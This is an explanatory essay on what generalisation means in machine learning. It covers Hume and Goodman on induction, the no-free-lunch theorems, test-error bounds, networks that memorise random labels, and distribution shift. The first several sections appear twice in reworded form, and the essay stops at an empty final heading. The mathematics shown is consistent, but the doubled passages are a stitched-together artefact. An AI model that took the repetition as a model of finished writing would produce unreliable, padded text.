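# What generalisation means in machine learning, and whether people do more than interpolate

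## Stating the question so that evidence can bear on it

In machine learning, generalisation means responding correctly or usefully to cases that the learner did not learn from. A spam filter generalises when it catches a new spam message, and a child generalises when she calls an unfamiliar dog a dog. Researchers use the word for several abilities, from handling another example of a familiar kind to applying a rule where nothing looks familiar, and a system can be good at one of these and bad at another. The word is also central to a public argument about large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many people hold that humans generalise while machines only interpolate, which means filling in the gaps between things they have already seen. Others answer that people, too, only rework what they have encountered.

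Both sides have serious defenders. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, write that humans excel at learning from a few examples, combining known parts and coping with noisy or shifted data, whereas statistical AI systems "struggle to generalise beyond their training distribution" (roughly, beyond the sort of data they learned from). *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the website of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, draws a similar contrast in mathematics. It says that current AI systems are very strong at searching and recombining existing ideas, but that "true novelty is still largely beyond their reach". On the other side, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, responds to the comforting thought that LLMs merely put existing knowledge together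 by saying that "quite a lot of perfectly good human mathematics" does the same. That is a weaker claim than the one people often make in its place, that *all* human novelty is recombination.

Impressive results have not settled the argument. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had stood since 1859. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof draws on 12 fields but, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, needed no new kind of mathematics. A sceptic can call that recombination. Less than a week after the news, a fellow researcher told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, and that this is why no AI has come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann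 hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, objects that a question takes years to gain such prestige, while the best models have done independent research-level mathematics for less than one. No machine could have passed this test yet, so the fact that none has is not evidence about machine creativity.

### Three unclear words

Part of the trouble is that "people generalise, machines interpolate" can be true or false depending on what its words mean.

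If "generalise" means predicting accurately on new cases that resemble the old ones, machines plainly do it, and statistical learning theory is largely about when they will. If it means coping with cases that differ from the training data, the claim that machines generalise is open to dispute, and Ilievski and colleagues point out that there is no general mathematical guarantee of success. The word can also refer to the process by which a learner forms a general idea, or to the idea itself. Bielefeld University's *humans and machines learn differently* (2025), a press release about Ilievski and colleagues' paper, describes the word as an "umbrella term" in AI research.

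It matters whether a claim is about performance or the process behind it. The psychologist Keith Holyoak grants that current LLMs do many cognitive tasks about as well as college students, but Holyoak (2026) argues that human creativity is distinguished by the nature of its underlying processes. Test scores alone can't refute that position. But it requires some knowledge of the human process, and the mathematician Daniel Litt told Nature that "we don't know what makes a human mathematician good at math".

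"Experience" is just as ambiguous. Suppose a person learns a new word from two pictures. They have gone far beyond their experience if it consists only of those pictures, but much less far if it includes everything that shaped them before the test (here called prior experience), such as decades of seeing objects and hearing words. Some accounts also count evolution as prior experience. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* likens natural selection to the way a network gradually fits its data. Ilievski and colleagues write that humans "seemingly" generalise beyond the distribution they have observed, and attribute this to strong prior assumptions that come from evolution, experience or both. A careful statement of the first side therefore already grants part of the second side's case.

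"Interpolate" strictly means predicting at a point inside the region that the known points enclose, but it is also used loosely for predicting anything that lies somehow "between" known examples. The loose sense can be made to fit nearly any success after the fact. The blog post *What does it mean that AI is “remixing existing work”?* (2025) makes the same complaint about the word "remixing". It argues that the word could describe ordinary language, so nobody can check the accusation until someone decides how small the remixed pieces can be.

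Gowers's experiment shows that whether an idea counts as new depends on how finely it is divided. He asked ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to improve a result by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, about how large the numbers in certain sets of integers need to be. Rajagopal's construction used numbers that grow exponentially with the size of the set. The model found replacement sets whose numbers grow only polynomially, which is far slower. As far as Rajagopal could tell, the key idea was "completely original". But he also traced constructions of its main ingredient back to 1938 and 1963, and found the rest of the proof very similar to his own. If the idea is divided finely enough, every piece is old, but the same is true of most human proofs.

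### A spring and three curves

A shop, for example, weighs parcels by hanging them from a spring. Parcels of 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilograms have stretched the spring by 1, 2, 3 and 4 centimetres respectively. The **learner** is whatever turns such measurements into predictions, whether a clerk with a ruler or a computer program. These four measurements are its **training set**. A **test case** is a parcel outside that set whose stretch the learner must predict.

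The **distribution** is the rule, usually unknown to the learner, that sets the probability of each possible case. Suppose customers bring parcels weighing from 1 to 4 kilograms in half-kilogram steps, with all seven weights equally likely. A 2.5-kilogram parcel missing from the training set is still in-distribution, because the rule that produced the training set can also produce it. A 5-kilogram parcel has probability zero under that rule, so it is out-of-distribution. It must come from a different distribution, for example because a new customer ships books.

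Now the learner needs a curve. Here are three that pass exactly through all four points, with *x* for kilograms and *y* for centimetres:

| Curve | Prediction at 2.5 kg | Prediction at 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| *y* = *x* | 2.5 cm | 5 cm |
| *y* = *x* + sin(π*x*) | 3.5 cm | 5 cm |
| *y* = *x* + (*x*−1)(*x*−2)(*x*−3)(*x*−4) | about 3.06 cm | 29 cm |

All three make zero error on the training set, so training error gives no reason to prefer one. Infinitely many other curves fit equally well. If we multiply the product of brackets in the last curve by any number *c*, the curve still passes through the four points, but its prediction at 5 kilograms becomes 5 + 24*c*, which can be any number, depending on *c*.

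The wavy middle curve agrees with the straight line at 5 kilograms, outside the measured range, but disagrees with it at 2.5 kilograms, in the middle of that range. Interpolation and extrapolation (predicting beyond the known points) both logically need an assumption, although people tend to talk as if interpolation were safe and mechanical and only extrapolation took insight. Someone who fills in the gap at 2.5 kilograms with a straight line has assumed that the spring does nothing odd between one measurement and the next.

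Almost everybody would draw the straight line, and for a real spring under a modest load they would be right. But their reason for preferring it comes from outside the four points, from experience with springs or a general preference for simple curves. **Inductive bias** is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. In Bayesian statistics it takes the form of a prior, the probabilities that a learner assigns to the possible answers before seeing any data. "Bias" is not a criticism here, since the clerk could not make any prediction without some bias.

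### Why more data would not help

The difficulty would remain even with a million measurements of the spring instead of four. David Hume gave the general argument, now called the problem of induction, in the eighteenth century. Every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the unobserved cases will resemble the observed ones. We cannot prove this assumption by logic, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature will change tomorrow. We cannot prove it from experience either, because to argue that nature will stay regular since it has been regular so far is to rely on the same assumption.

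Nelson Goodman raised a further problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Even if we grant Hume's assumption that the future will resemble the past, we still have to say in which respect. Goodman illustrated this with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before some fixed future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses predict different colours for the first emerald that somebody digs up after that date.

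"Grue" seems rigged because its definition contains a date, but Goodman pointed out that "green" would seem rigged in the same way to someone who grew up with different words. He defined "bleen" as applying to things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen". Goodman's own solution was that we project "green" because speakers have successfully projected it many times before, which makes it better "entrenched". That may well describe what people do, but it also means that the preference for "green" comes from prior experience of using words, not from the emeralds.

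### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning are mathematical results related to these arguments. The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved the first of them in the 1990s, and describes them as, loosely, a formal version of worries that go back to Hume. They show that all learning algorithms are equally good when performance is averaged in a particular way, but people often leave out that condition when summarising them.

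Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, begin with a learner who guesses on each of three mornings whether that day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. Three days allow 2³ = 8 possible histories. A learner here is a table with one guess for every possible record so far. There are seven such records (one before the first breakfast, two before the second and four before the third), so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible learners.

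For any of the 128 learners, each pattern of right and wrong guesses over the three days occurs in exactly one history. So the learner makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, it is wrong half the time. This holds for the learner that expects more of the same, the one that always expects a change, and the one that says "tasty" every morning.

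The full theorem concerns classification, where a learner assigns labels to cases and chance may play a part in which label is correct. There is a finite stock of possible cases. A "learning situation" is one particular distribution over pairs of case and label. The theorem averages a learner's error over all such situations, giving them equal weight, and over the training sets that each situation might produce. It counts only errors on cases outside the training set. With two labels, and with every prediction simply right or wrong, the result is

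E[*L*(*A*, *S*, *D*)] = 1/2 for every learner *A*,

where *L* is the error that *A* makes, after training on the set *S*, on cases not in *S*; the expectation E runs over sets *S* drawn from *D* and over distributions *D* drawn uniformly from all the possible ones.

The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on that uniform draw. In the oatmeal example, giving all eight histories equal weight is the same as assuming that a fair coin toss decides each morning whether the bowl is tasty. Yesterday's bowl then carries no information about today's, so nobody can learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the general point that the uniform average can be seen as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. The theorem is therefore no evidence that learning fails in the world we live in, where the taste of oatmeal usually depends on the cook rather than on a coin toss.

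Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns against taking the theorems as an endorsement of the uniform distribution, which serves there as a tool for comparing algorithms. He adds that saying the real world isn't uniform does not, on its own, give anyone a reason to prefer one learner over another. How well a learner does depends on how well its way of generalising is aligned with the problems it meets, and one has to argue for that alignment.

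Wolpert's favourite illustration is cross-validation, the standard practice of trying several methods on held-back data and keeping the one that does best. A scientist who kept the worst method instead would do just as well on average over all possible problems, counting the size of each win and loss. Wolpert wouldn't expect anyone to work that way, but he argues that our confidence in the ordinary practice rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down formally.

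Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this leaves too bleak an impression. They argue that many standard methods are meant to take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate answers that the user chooses. For the spring, the model might be "straight lines". Given that choice, learning theory can show that picking the line with the smallest error is a better policy than picking the line with the largest. I see no conflict with the theorem itself, since the bias is still there, and the user has supplied it openly by choosing the model.

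## Stating the question so that evidence can bear on it

In machine learning, generalisation means giving correct or useful responses to cases that the learner did not learn from. A spam filter generalises when it catches a spam message that was not in its training data, and a child generalises when she calls an unfamiliar dog a dog. Researchers use the word for several abilities, from handling another example of a familiar kind to applying a rule where nothing looks familiar, and a system can be good at one and bad at another. The word is also central to a public argument about large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many people hold that humans generalise while machines only interpolate, or fill in the gaps between things they have already seen. Others answer that people, too, only rework what they have encountered.

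Both sides have serious defenders. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, write that humans excel at learning from a few examples, combining known parts and coping with noisy or shifted data, whereas statistical AI systems "struggle to generalise beyond their training distribution" (roughly, beyond the sort of data they learned from). *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the website of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, makes a similar distinction in mathematics, saying that current AI systems are very strong at searching and recombining existing ideas but that "true novelty is still largely beyond their reach". On the other side, the mathematician Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, answers the comforting thought that LLMs merely put existing knowledge together by saying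 that "quite a lot of perfectly good human mathematics" does the same. This claim is weaker than the one people often substitute for it, that *all* human novelty is recombination.

Impressive results have not settled the argument. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had stood since 1859. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, though its steps range over 12 fields. A sceptic can call that large-scale recombination. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) recalls a fellow researcher saying, less than a week after the news, that no AI has come up with a *question* on a par with the Riemann hypothesis because AI is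 incapable of genuine creativity. Häggström objects that a question takes years to gain that sort of prestige, while the best models have done independent research-level mathematics for less than one year. No machine could have passed this test yet, so the fact that none has is not evidence about machine creativity.

### Three unclear words

Part of the trouble is that "people generalise, machines interpolate" can be true or false depending on what its words mean.

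Whether machines generalise depends on what the word means. If it means predicting accurately on new cases that resemble the old ones, machines plainly do it, and statistical learning theory exists largely to explain when they will. If it means coping with cases that differ from the training data, the answer is open to dispute, and Ilievski and colleagues point out that there is no general mathematical guarantee of success. The word can also refer to the process by which a learner forms a general idea, or to the resulting idea. Bielefeld University's *humans and machines learn differently* (2025), a press release about Ilievski and colleagues' paper, calls it an "umbrella term" in AI research.

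Which evidence is relevant depends on whether a claim is about performance or the process behind it. Holyoak (2026), a psychologist, grants that current LLMs do many cognitive tasks about as well as college students, but holds that human creativity is distinctive in its underlying processes. A test score alone can't refute that position. But the position requires some knowledge of the human process, and the mathematician Daniel Litt told Nature that "we don't know what makes a human mathematician good at math".

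"Experience" is just as ambiguous. If a person learns a new word from two pictures, and only those pictures count as experience, the person has gone far beyond it. The leap looks much shorter if experience includes everything that shaped the person before the test (the person's *prior experience*), such as years of seeing objects and hearing words. Some accounts also include evolution. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, for example, likens natural selection to the way a network gradually fits its data. Ilievski and colleagues write that humans "seemingly" generalise beyond the distribution they have observed, and explain this by strong prior assumptions that people owe to evolution, experience or both. This careful statement of the first side's position already accepts part of the second side's.

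In the strict sense, "interpolate" means predicting at a point inside the region that the known points enclose. In the loose sense, it means predicting anything that lies somehow "between" known examples, which can describe nearly any success after the fact. The blog post *What does it mean that AI is “remixing existing work”?* (2025) makes the same complaint about "remixing", because the word could describe ordinary language, and nobody can check the accusation until someone decides how small the pieces should be.

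Whether an idea counts as new depends heavily on how finely it is divided into parts, as an experiment by Gowers shows. He asked ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to improve a result by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, about how large the numbers in certain sets of integers need to be. Rajagopal's construction used numbers that grow exponentially with the size of the set. The model found replacement sets whose numbers grow only polynomially, which is far slower. Rajagopal judged the key idea to be, as far as he could tell, "completely original". He also traced constructions of its main ingredient back to 1938 and 1963, and found much of the remaining proof very similar to his own. The idea as a whole was therefore new to the person best placed to know, even though it consists largely of things that mathematicians already had. A great many human proofs could be broken down into known parts in the same way.

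### A spring and three curves

Suppose a shop weighs parcels by hanging them from a spring. The clerk has found that parcels of 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilograms stretch the spring by 1, 2, 3 and 4 centimetres. The *learner* is whatever turns such measurements into predictions, whether the clerk with a ruler or a computer program. The four measurements are its *training set*. A *test case* is a parcel outside that set whose stretch the learner must predict.

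The *distribution* is the rule, usually unknown to the learner, that fixes how probable each possible case is. Suppose customers bring parcels in half-kilogram steps from 1 to 4 kilograms, all seven weights equally often. A 2.5-kilogram parcel that the learner has not seen is still in-distribution, because the rule that produced the training set can produce it too. A 5-kilogram parcel is out-of-distribution, because it has probability zero under that rule and can only come from a different one, for example after a new customer starts shipping books.

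Now the learner needs a curve. Here are three that pass exactly through all four points, with *x* for kilograms and *y* for centimetres:

| Curve | Prediction at 2.5 kg | Prediction at 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| *y* = *x* | 2.5 cm | 5 cm |
| *y* = *x* + sin(π*x*) | 3.5 cm | 5 cm |
| *y* = *x* + (*x*−1)(*x*−2)(*x*−3)(*x*−4) | about 3.06 cm | 29 cm |

All three make zero error on the training set, so the training set gives no reason to choose between them. Infinitely many other curves also fit it exactly. If we multiply the product of brackets in the last curve by any number *c*, the curve still passes through the four points, but its prediction at 5 kilograms becomes 5 + 24*c*, which can be any number we like, depending on *c*.

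The wavy middle curve agrees with the straight line at 5 kilograms, outside the measured range, but disagrees with it at 2.5 kilograms, in the middle of that range. Interpolation and extrapolation (predicting beyond the known points) both logically need an assumption, though people tend to talk as if interpolation were safe and mechanical and only extrapolation took insight. Someone who fills the gap at 2.5 kilograms with a straight line has assumed that the spring does nothing odd between measurements.

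Almost everybody would draw the straight line, and for a real spring under a modest load they would be right. But their reason for choosing it comes from outside the four points, from experience with springs or a general liking for simple curves. This is an example of *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. In Bayesian statistics, it takes the form of a prior, the probabilities a learner assigns to the possible answers before seeing any data. "Bias" is not a criticism here, because without some bias the clerk could not make any prediction.

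### Why more data would not help

The difficulty would remain with a million measurements of the spring instead of four. David Hume, who also held that the mind builds its ideas out of earlier impressions, gave the general argument in the eighteenth century, and it is now known as the problem of induction. Every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the unobserved ones will resemble the observed. Logic cannot prove this assumption, since there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature will change tomorrow. Experience cannot prove it either, since the argument that nature has been regular so far and will therefore stay regular already relies on it.

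Nelson Goodman raised a further problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Even if we grant Hume's assumption that the future will resemble the past, we still have to say in which respect. Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is examined before some fixed future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two hypotheses imply different colours for the first emerald dug up after that date.

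The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but Goodman argued that this doesn't make it more artificial than "green". He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if somebody examines them before the date, and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if somebody examines it before the date, and otherwise bleen", so to that speaker "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. Goodman's solution was that we project "green" onto new cases because speakers have so often done so before, which makes it, in his term, better entrenched. That may well describe what people do, but it also means that the preference for "green" comes from how people have used words in the past, and not from the emeralds.

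### The no-free-lunch theorem

The No Free Lunch theorems are a mathematical counterpart to these arguments in machine learning. Wolpert, who proved the first of them in the 1990s, describes them in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) as, loosely, a formal version of worries that go back to Hume. People often summarise them as "all learning algorithms are equally good", which is true only on a particular average, so it matters what the average is taken over.

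Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, begin with an example in which a learner guesses on each of three mornings whether that day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. Three days allow 2³ = 8 possible histories. A learner here is a table with one guess for every possible record of earlier bowls. There are seven such records (one before the first breakfast, two before the second and four before the third), so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible learners.

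For any of the 128 learners, each pattern of right and wrong guesses over the three days occurs in exactly one history. So the learner makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, it is wrong half the time. This is true of the learner that expects more of the same, the one that always expects a change, and the one that guesses "tasty" every morning.

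The full theorem concerns classification, where a learner assigns labels to cases and chance may play a part in which label is correct. There is a finite stock of possible cases. A "learning situation" is one particular distribution over pairs of case and label. The theorem averages a learner's error over all such situations, with equal weight for each, and over the training sets that each situation might produce. Only errors on cases outside the training set count. With two labels, and with every prediction simply right or wrong, the result is

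E[*L*(*A*, *S*, *D*)] = 1/2 for every learner *A*,

where *L* is the error that *A* makes, after training on the set *S*, on cases not in *S*. The expectation E runs over random training sets *S* from the distribution *D*, and over a uniform random choice of *D* from all the possible distributions.

The theorem's result depends mainly on that uniform choice. In the oatmeal example, giving all eight histories equal weight is the same as supposing that a fair coin toss decides each morning whether the bowl is tasty. Yesterday's bowl then carries no information about today's, so nobody can learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the general point that the uniform average amounts to an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. The theorem is therefore no evidence that learning fails in the world we live in, where the taste of breakfast usually depends on the cook.

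Wolpert uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms, and warns against taking the theorems as an endorsement of it. But he adds that the real world's not being uniform is not, on its own, a reason to prefer one learner over another. How well a learner does depends on how well its way of generalising is aligned with the problems it meets, and anyone who prefers a learner has to argue for that alignment.

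Wolpert's example is cross-validation, the standard practice of trying several methods on held-back data and keeping the one that does best. A scientist who kept the worst method instead would do equally well over all possible problems, if wins and losses are weighted by their size. Hardly anyone would want to work that way, but our confidence in the ordinary practice rests on an assumption about the world that, according to Wolpert, nobody has formalised.

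Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue against the bleak view that no learning method is better justified than another. They argue that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate answers that the user has chosen. For the spring, the model might be "straight lines". Relative to that choice, learning theory can show that picking the line with the smallest error is a better policy than picking the line with the largest. The bias is still there, but the user has supplied it openly. On both accounts, no learner can start from data alone, with no inductive bias, and do well whatever the world is like.

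This argument applies to any learner, whatever it is made of. A person guessing about the oatmeal is following one of the same 128 tables, unless she also uses something else, such as the smell from the kitchen or her opinion of the cook, in which case she is relying on prior experience. Ilievski and colleagues bring up the theorem as a limit on statistical machines "in the absence of prior knowledge", but the same limit applies to a human without prior knowledge. So saying that a machine succeeds only because of its built-in assumptions cannot, by itself, distinguish machines from people. The two may well differ in which biases they have, where those biases came from and how well they suit the world, but we need evidence to tell.

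### An order for judging the dispute

Anyone judging the dispute should choose a definition of generalisation before looking at any results. Otherwise it is too easy to do what the researcher in Häggström's anecdote did, and find a new requirement within days after the old one was met. They should then give the test that goes with the definition to people as well as machines, since a machine's failure is no evidence of a human advantage if people fail on the same cases.

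Test scores should be reported alongside the prior experience of whoever or whatever took the test. For a model, this is its training data. For a person, it is a lifetime of perception and teaching, and there is dispute about whether evolution counts too. It is worth asking whether a new idea or proof is more than a recombination of things already known only after this experience has been reported, and the size of the pieces being recombined should be fixed in advance.

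After that, the judge can look for a world model, an internal structure that mirrors how part of the world works and that a learner can use to predict, plan or answer "what if" questions. Even if two clerks draw the same line, the one who understands springs has grounds for a prediction at 5 kilograms that the one with only a ruler lacks. Last, the judge can ask whether any remaining gap is a difference in kind, meaning one that more data, computation or practice of the same sort would not remove. A single set of scores cannot show this, because a permanent gap and one that could later be closed can produce the same scores.

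## Testing on new cases, from the same source or a changed one

The oldest definition of generalisation in machine learning, and the easiest to test, is performance on new cases. Researchers set aside some of their cases, train the learner on the rest, and count its mistakes on the ones it has not seen. The test measures *in-distribution generalisation* if the cases set aside come from the same distribution as the training cases, and *out-of-distribution generalisation* if they come from a different one. When the distribution differs, the score depends on what changed and by how much.

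### Two error rates and the gap between them

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the same-distribution case with mangoes. A buyer who has tasted some mangoes wants to predict from a new one's colour and softness whether it is good. A *classifier* is any rule that labels each combination of colour and softness "good" or "bad". The theory assumes that the old and new mangoes are all drawn independently from one fixed distribution *D*, which the buyer does not know.

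The *true risk* of a classifier *h* is the probability that it mislabels a mango drawn at random from *D*:

*L*<sub>D</sub>(*h*) = P[*h*(*X*) ≠ *Y*],

where *X* is the mango's colour and softness and *Y* is its correct label. The *empirical risk*, *L*<sub>S</sub>(*h*), is the share of mangoes in an actual sample *S* that *h* mislabels. When *S* is the training sample, the distance between the two numbers, |*L*<sub>D</sub>(*h*) − *L*<sub>S</sub>(*h*)|, is the *generalisation gap*.

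Suppose 70 per cent of mangoes are good, and a buyer memorises the 20 she has tasted and calls every other mango bad. Her empirical risk is zero and her true risk is about 70 per cent, a gap of about 70 percentage points. A buyer who tosses a coin has almost no gap on average, because he is wrong about half the time on old and new mangoes alike. A small gap means only that the error on the training examples is close to the error on new ones, so a useful classifier also needs a low error.

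### How far to trust a test score

Nobody can calculate the true risk without knowing *D*, but held-out cases give an estimate, and an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024), in *A framework for supervised learning*, derive the result for a single classifier. Score each test case 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. These scores behave like independent tosses of a biased coin that lands on 1 with probability equal to the true risk. Their average is the empirical risk, and for *n* cases Hoeffding's inequality gives

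P(|*L*<sub>S</sub>(*h*) − *L*<sub>D</sub>(*h*)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e<sup>−2*n*ε²</sup>.

For 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve, which gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2*n*). With 1,000 cases, that is √(3.69 / 2,000), or about 0.043. So if a spam filter mislabels 8% of 1,000 held-out messages, we can be 95% confident that its true error lies between about 3.7% and 12.3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many messages. The formula doesn't depend on how the classifier works.

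MLweb's *My first error bound (and why it is useless)* points out that the bound holds only for a classifier fixed before anyone looks at the sample. Held-out cases meet this condition because training ends before the test starts. Training cases don't, since the learner chose the classifier for doing well on them. A team that tries many classifiers on the same held-out cases and reports the best one has the same problem.

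A bound for a whole class of models deals with this by covering every candidate at once, so that it also covers whichever one the learner picks. With *m* candidates, Bloch and colleagues add up the *m* probabilities of a misleading score, and the margin becomes

ε = √((ln *m* + ln(2/δ)) / 2*n*),

where δ is the permitted chance of error, here 0.05. For 1,000 cases and a million candidates, the margin is about 9.4 percentage points. That is only a little more than twice the margin for one classifier, because *m* enters through its logarithm. The same reasoning shows that the classifier with the best score is at most 2ε worse than the best one in the class.

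Many classes are infinite, such as the class of all straight lines dividing good mangoes from bad on a chart of colour against softness. Learning theory then replaces the count with *capacity*, which measures how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. For two labels, the standard measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines on a flat chart can do this for some sets of three points but for no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. The field's central theorem is that a class has such a guarantee, good for every distribution, if and only if its capacity is finite. The number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to capacity. As Sterkenburg and colleagues mention, the sine curves sin(α*x*) have one parameter and infinite capacity.

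### Networks that could memorise everything

This theory led statisticians to expect poor performance on new cases from any model flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that this expectation was a poor guide to neural networks. They trained a network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, using the correct labels. It classified 100 per cent of the training pictures and 85.75 per cent of the test pictures correctly.

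Then they replaced the training labels with random ones and retrained the same network with the same settings. It still reached 100 per cent on the training pictures, which it could only do by memorising the labels. On the test it scored 9.78 per cent, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20 per cent of random labels. Networks could even fit random labels to pictures of pure noise.

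The classical bounds are uninformative for a class of models flexible enough to fit any labels. Yet the network did well on the real task, scoring 85.75 per cent with two of the usual methods for discouraging complexity switched off. Switching them on raised the score only to about 89 per cent, so they weren't the main reason for its success. These results are consistent with the mathematics, which requires low capacity only for a guarantee. A learner can succeed without a guarantee if its biases happen to suit the data.

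This result matters for the dispute about people and machines because it shows that a network with room to store its whole training set does not necessarily just store it. The two networks had the same capacity, and one of them could label new photographs.

A second surprise became known as *double descent*. In the classical picture, test error first falls as models get more flexible, because they can capture more of the real pattern, and then rises as they start to fit noise. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported that test error fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum, once models were more flexible than they needed to be to fit their training data perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that double descent had been seen decades earlier, and that for several older methods, though not for deep networks, a later analysis recovers the classical curve by counting parameters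 differently.

Researchers in this area also use "interpolates" to mean that a model fits its training data exactly. All three curves for the spring do this, and all three also make predictions for parcels heavier than any in the training set. So the finding that neural networks interpolate in this sense doesn't support the claim that they only fill gaps. That claim is about where the new cases lie relative to the old ones.

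### What memorising does to generalisation

Few researchers now treat memorisation and generalisation as opposites. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives one reason why a network that could memorise might still find the general pattern. Training adjusts the network a little at a time to reduce its errors. Many examples that share a pattern push the adjustments in the same direction, so the network learns the pattern quickly. It learns a quirk of one example more slowly because only that example pushes towards it.

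A network may later memorise the quirks without much harm if they distort its predictions only for very similar cases, since it can still use the general pattern everywhere else. Memorising can even help. Penguins differ from other birds in many ways, and a learner that stores them as exceptions doesn't have to change what it has learned about other birds to fit them in.

Memorisation causes errors when a new case resembles a memorised one but has a different answer. According to the same essay, language models often fail when somebody rewrites a famous brainteaser to make it easy, because they give the answer to the original. This is clearly a failure to generalise, but it might be confined to puzzles that resemble famous ones. Finding out would require tests on other problems.

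Why such large networks generalise so well is still partly unexplained. A popular explanation is that training has a built-in preference for simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems seem to support this explanation but don't. Those theorems are about the simplicity of a *class* of models, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for a single model. How simple a function looks also depends on the language used to describe it, which is close to Goodman's point about "green" and "grue". Sterkenburg and colleagues consider whether the world itself is simple, whether people collect and sort data in ways that leave simple patterns in it, and whether the assumption of simplicity holds only in particular domains, but they don't endorse any of these ideas.

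### Three ways for the source to change

So far we have assumed that test cases come from the same distribution as training cases. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes how that assumption can fail by splitting the distribution into two factors, *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*), where *p*(*x*) is how often each input *x* occurs and *p*(*y*|*x*) is how probable each label *y* is for a given input.

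Sometimes only the inputs change, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. Suppose a classifier trained on photographs taken on clear days has to label photographs taken in fog. The fog changes the pixels, but the right label for a photograph of a dog is still "dog".

A change in how often each label occurs is easier to overlook. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients with flu have both fever and a cough, and so do 10 per cent of patients without it. In a quiet month, 10 patients in 1,000 have flu. Eight of them show both symptoms, along with 99 of the others, so a patient with both symptoms has about a 7 per cent chance of flu. In an epidemic, 200 patients in 1,000 have flu. Now 160 of them show both symptoms, along with 80 of the others, so the chance is two in three. The symptoms are as common as before within each group, but a classifier trained in the quiet month will now miss most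 cases. Someone who knows the new frequency of flu can correct the predictions without retraining the classifier.

The relation between input and label can also change. In Hupkes and colleagues' example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. They call this "label shift", although many statisticians use that term for a change in label frequency and call this kind of change "concept shift". Such a change makes a poor test of generalisation unless the learner gets some clue to it, because the old data strongly supports the wrong answer.

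A learner may be unable to detect that its inputs have changed. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that we cannot expect a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs to recognise a picture that shows neither. It learned features that separate the two animals, and these may be useless for spotting a third thing. People who use such models have to think about the change themselves. The blog post *Thinking about statistical modeling, overfitting, and generalization error* (2023) suggests that when somebody fits a model to one data set and uses it in another setting, modelling the differences between the two may matter more than overfitting.

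### Out of which distribution?

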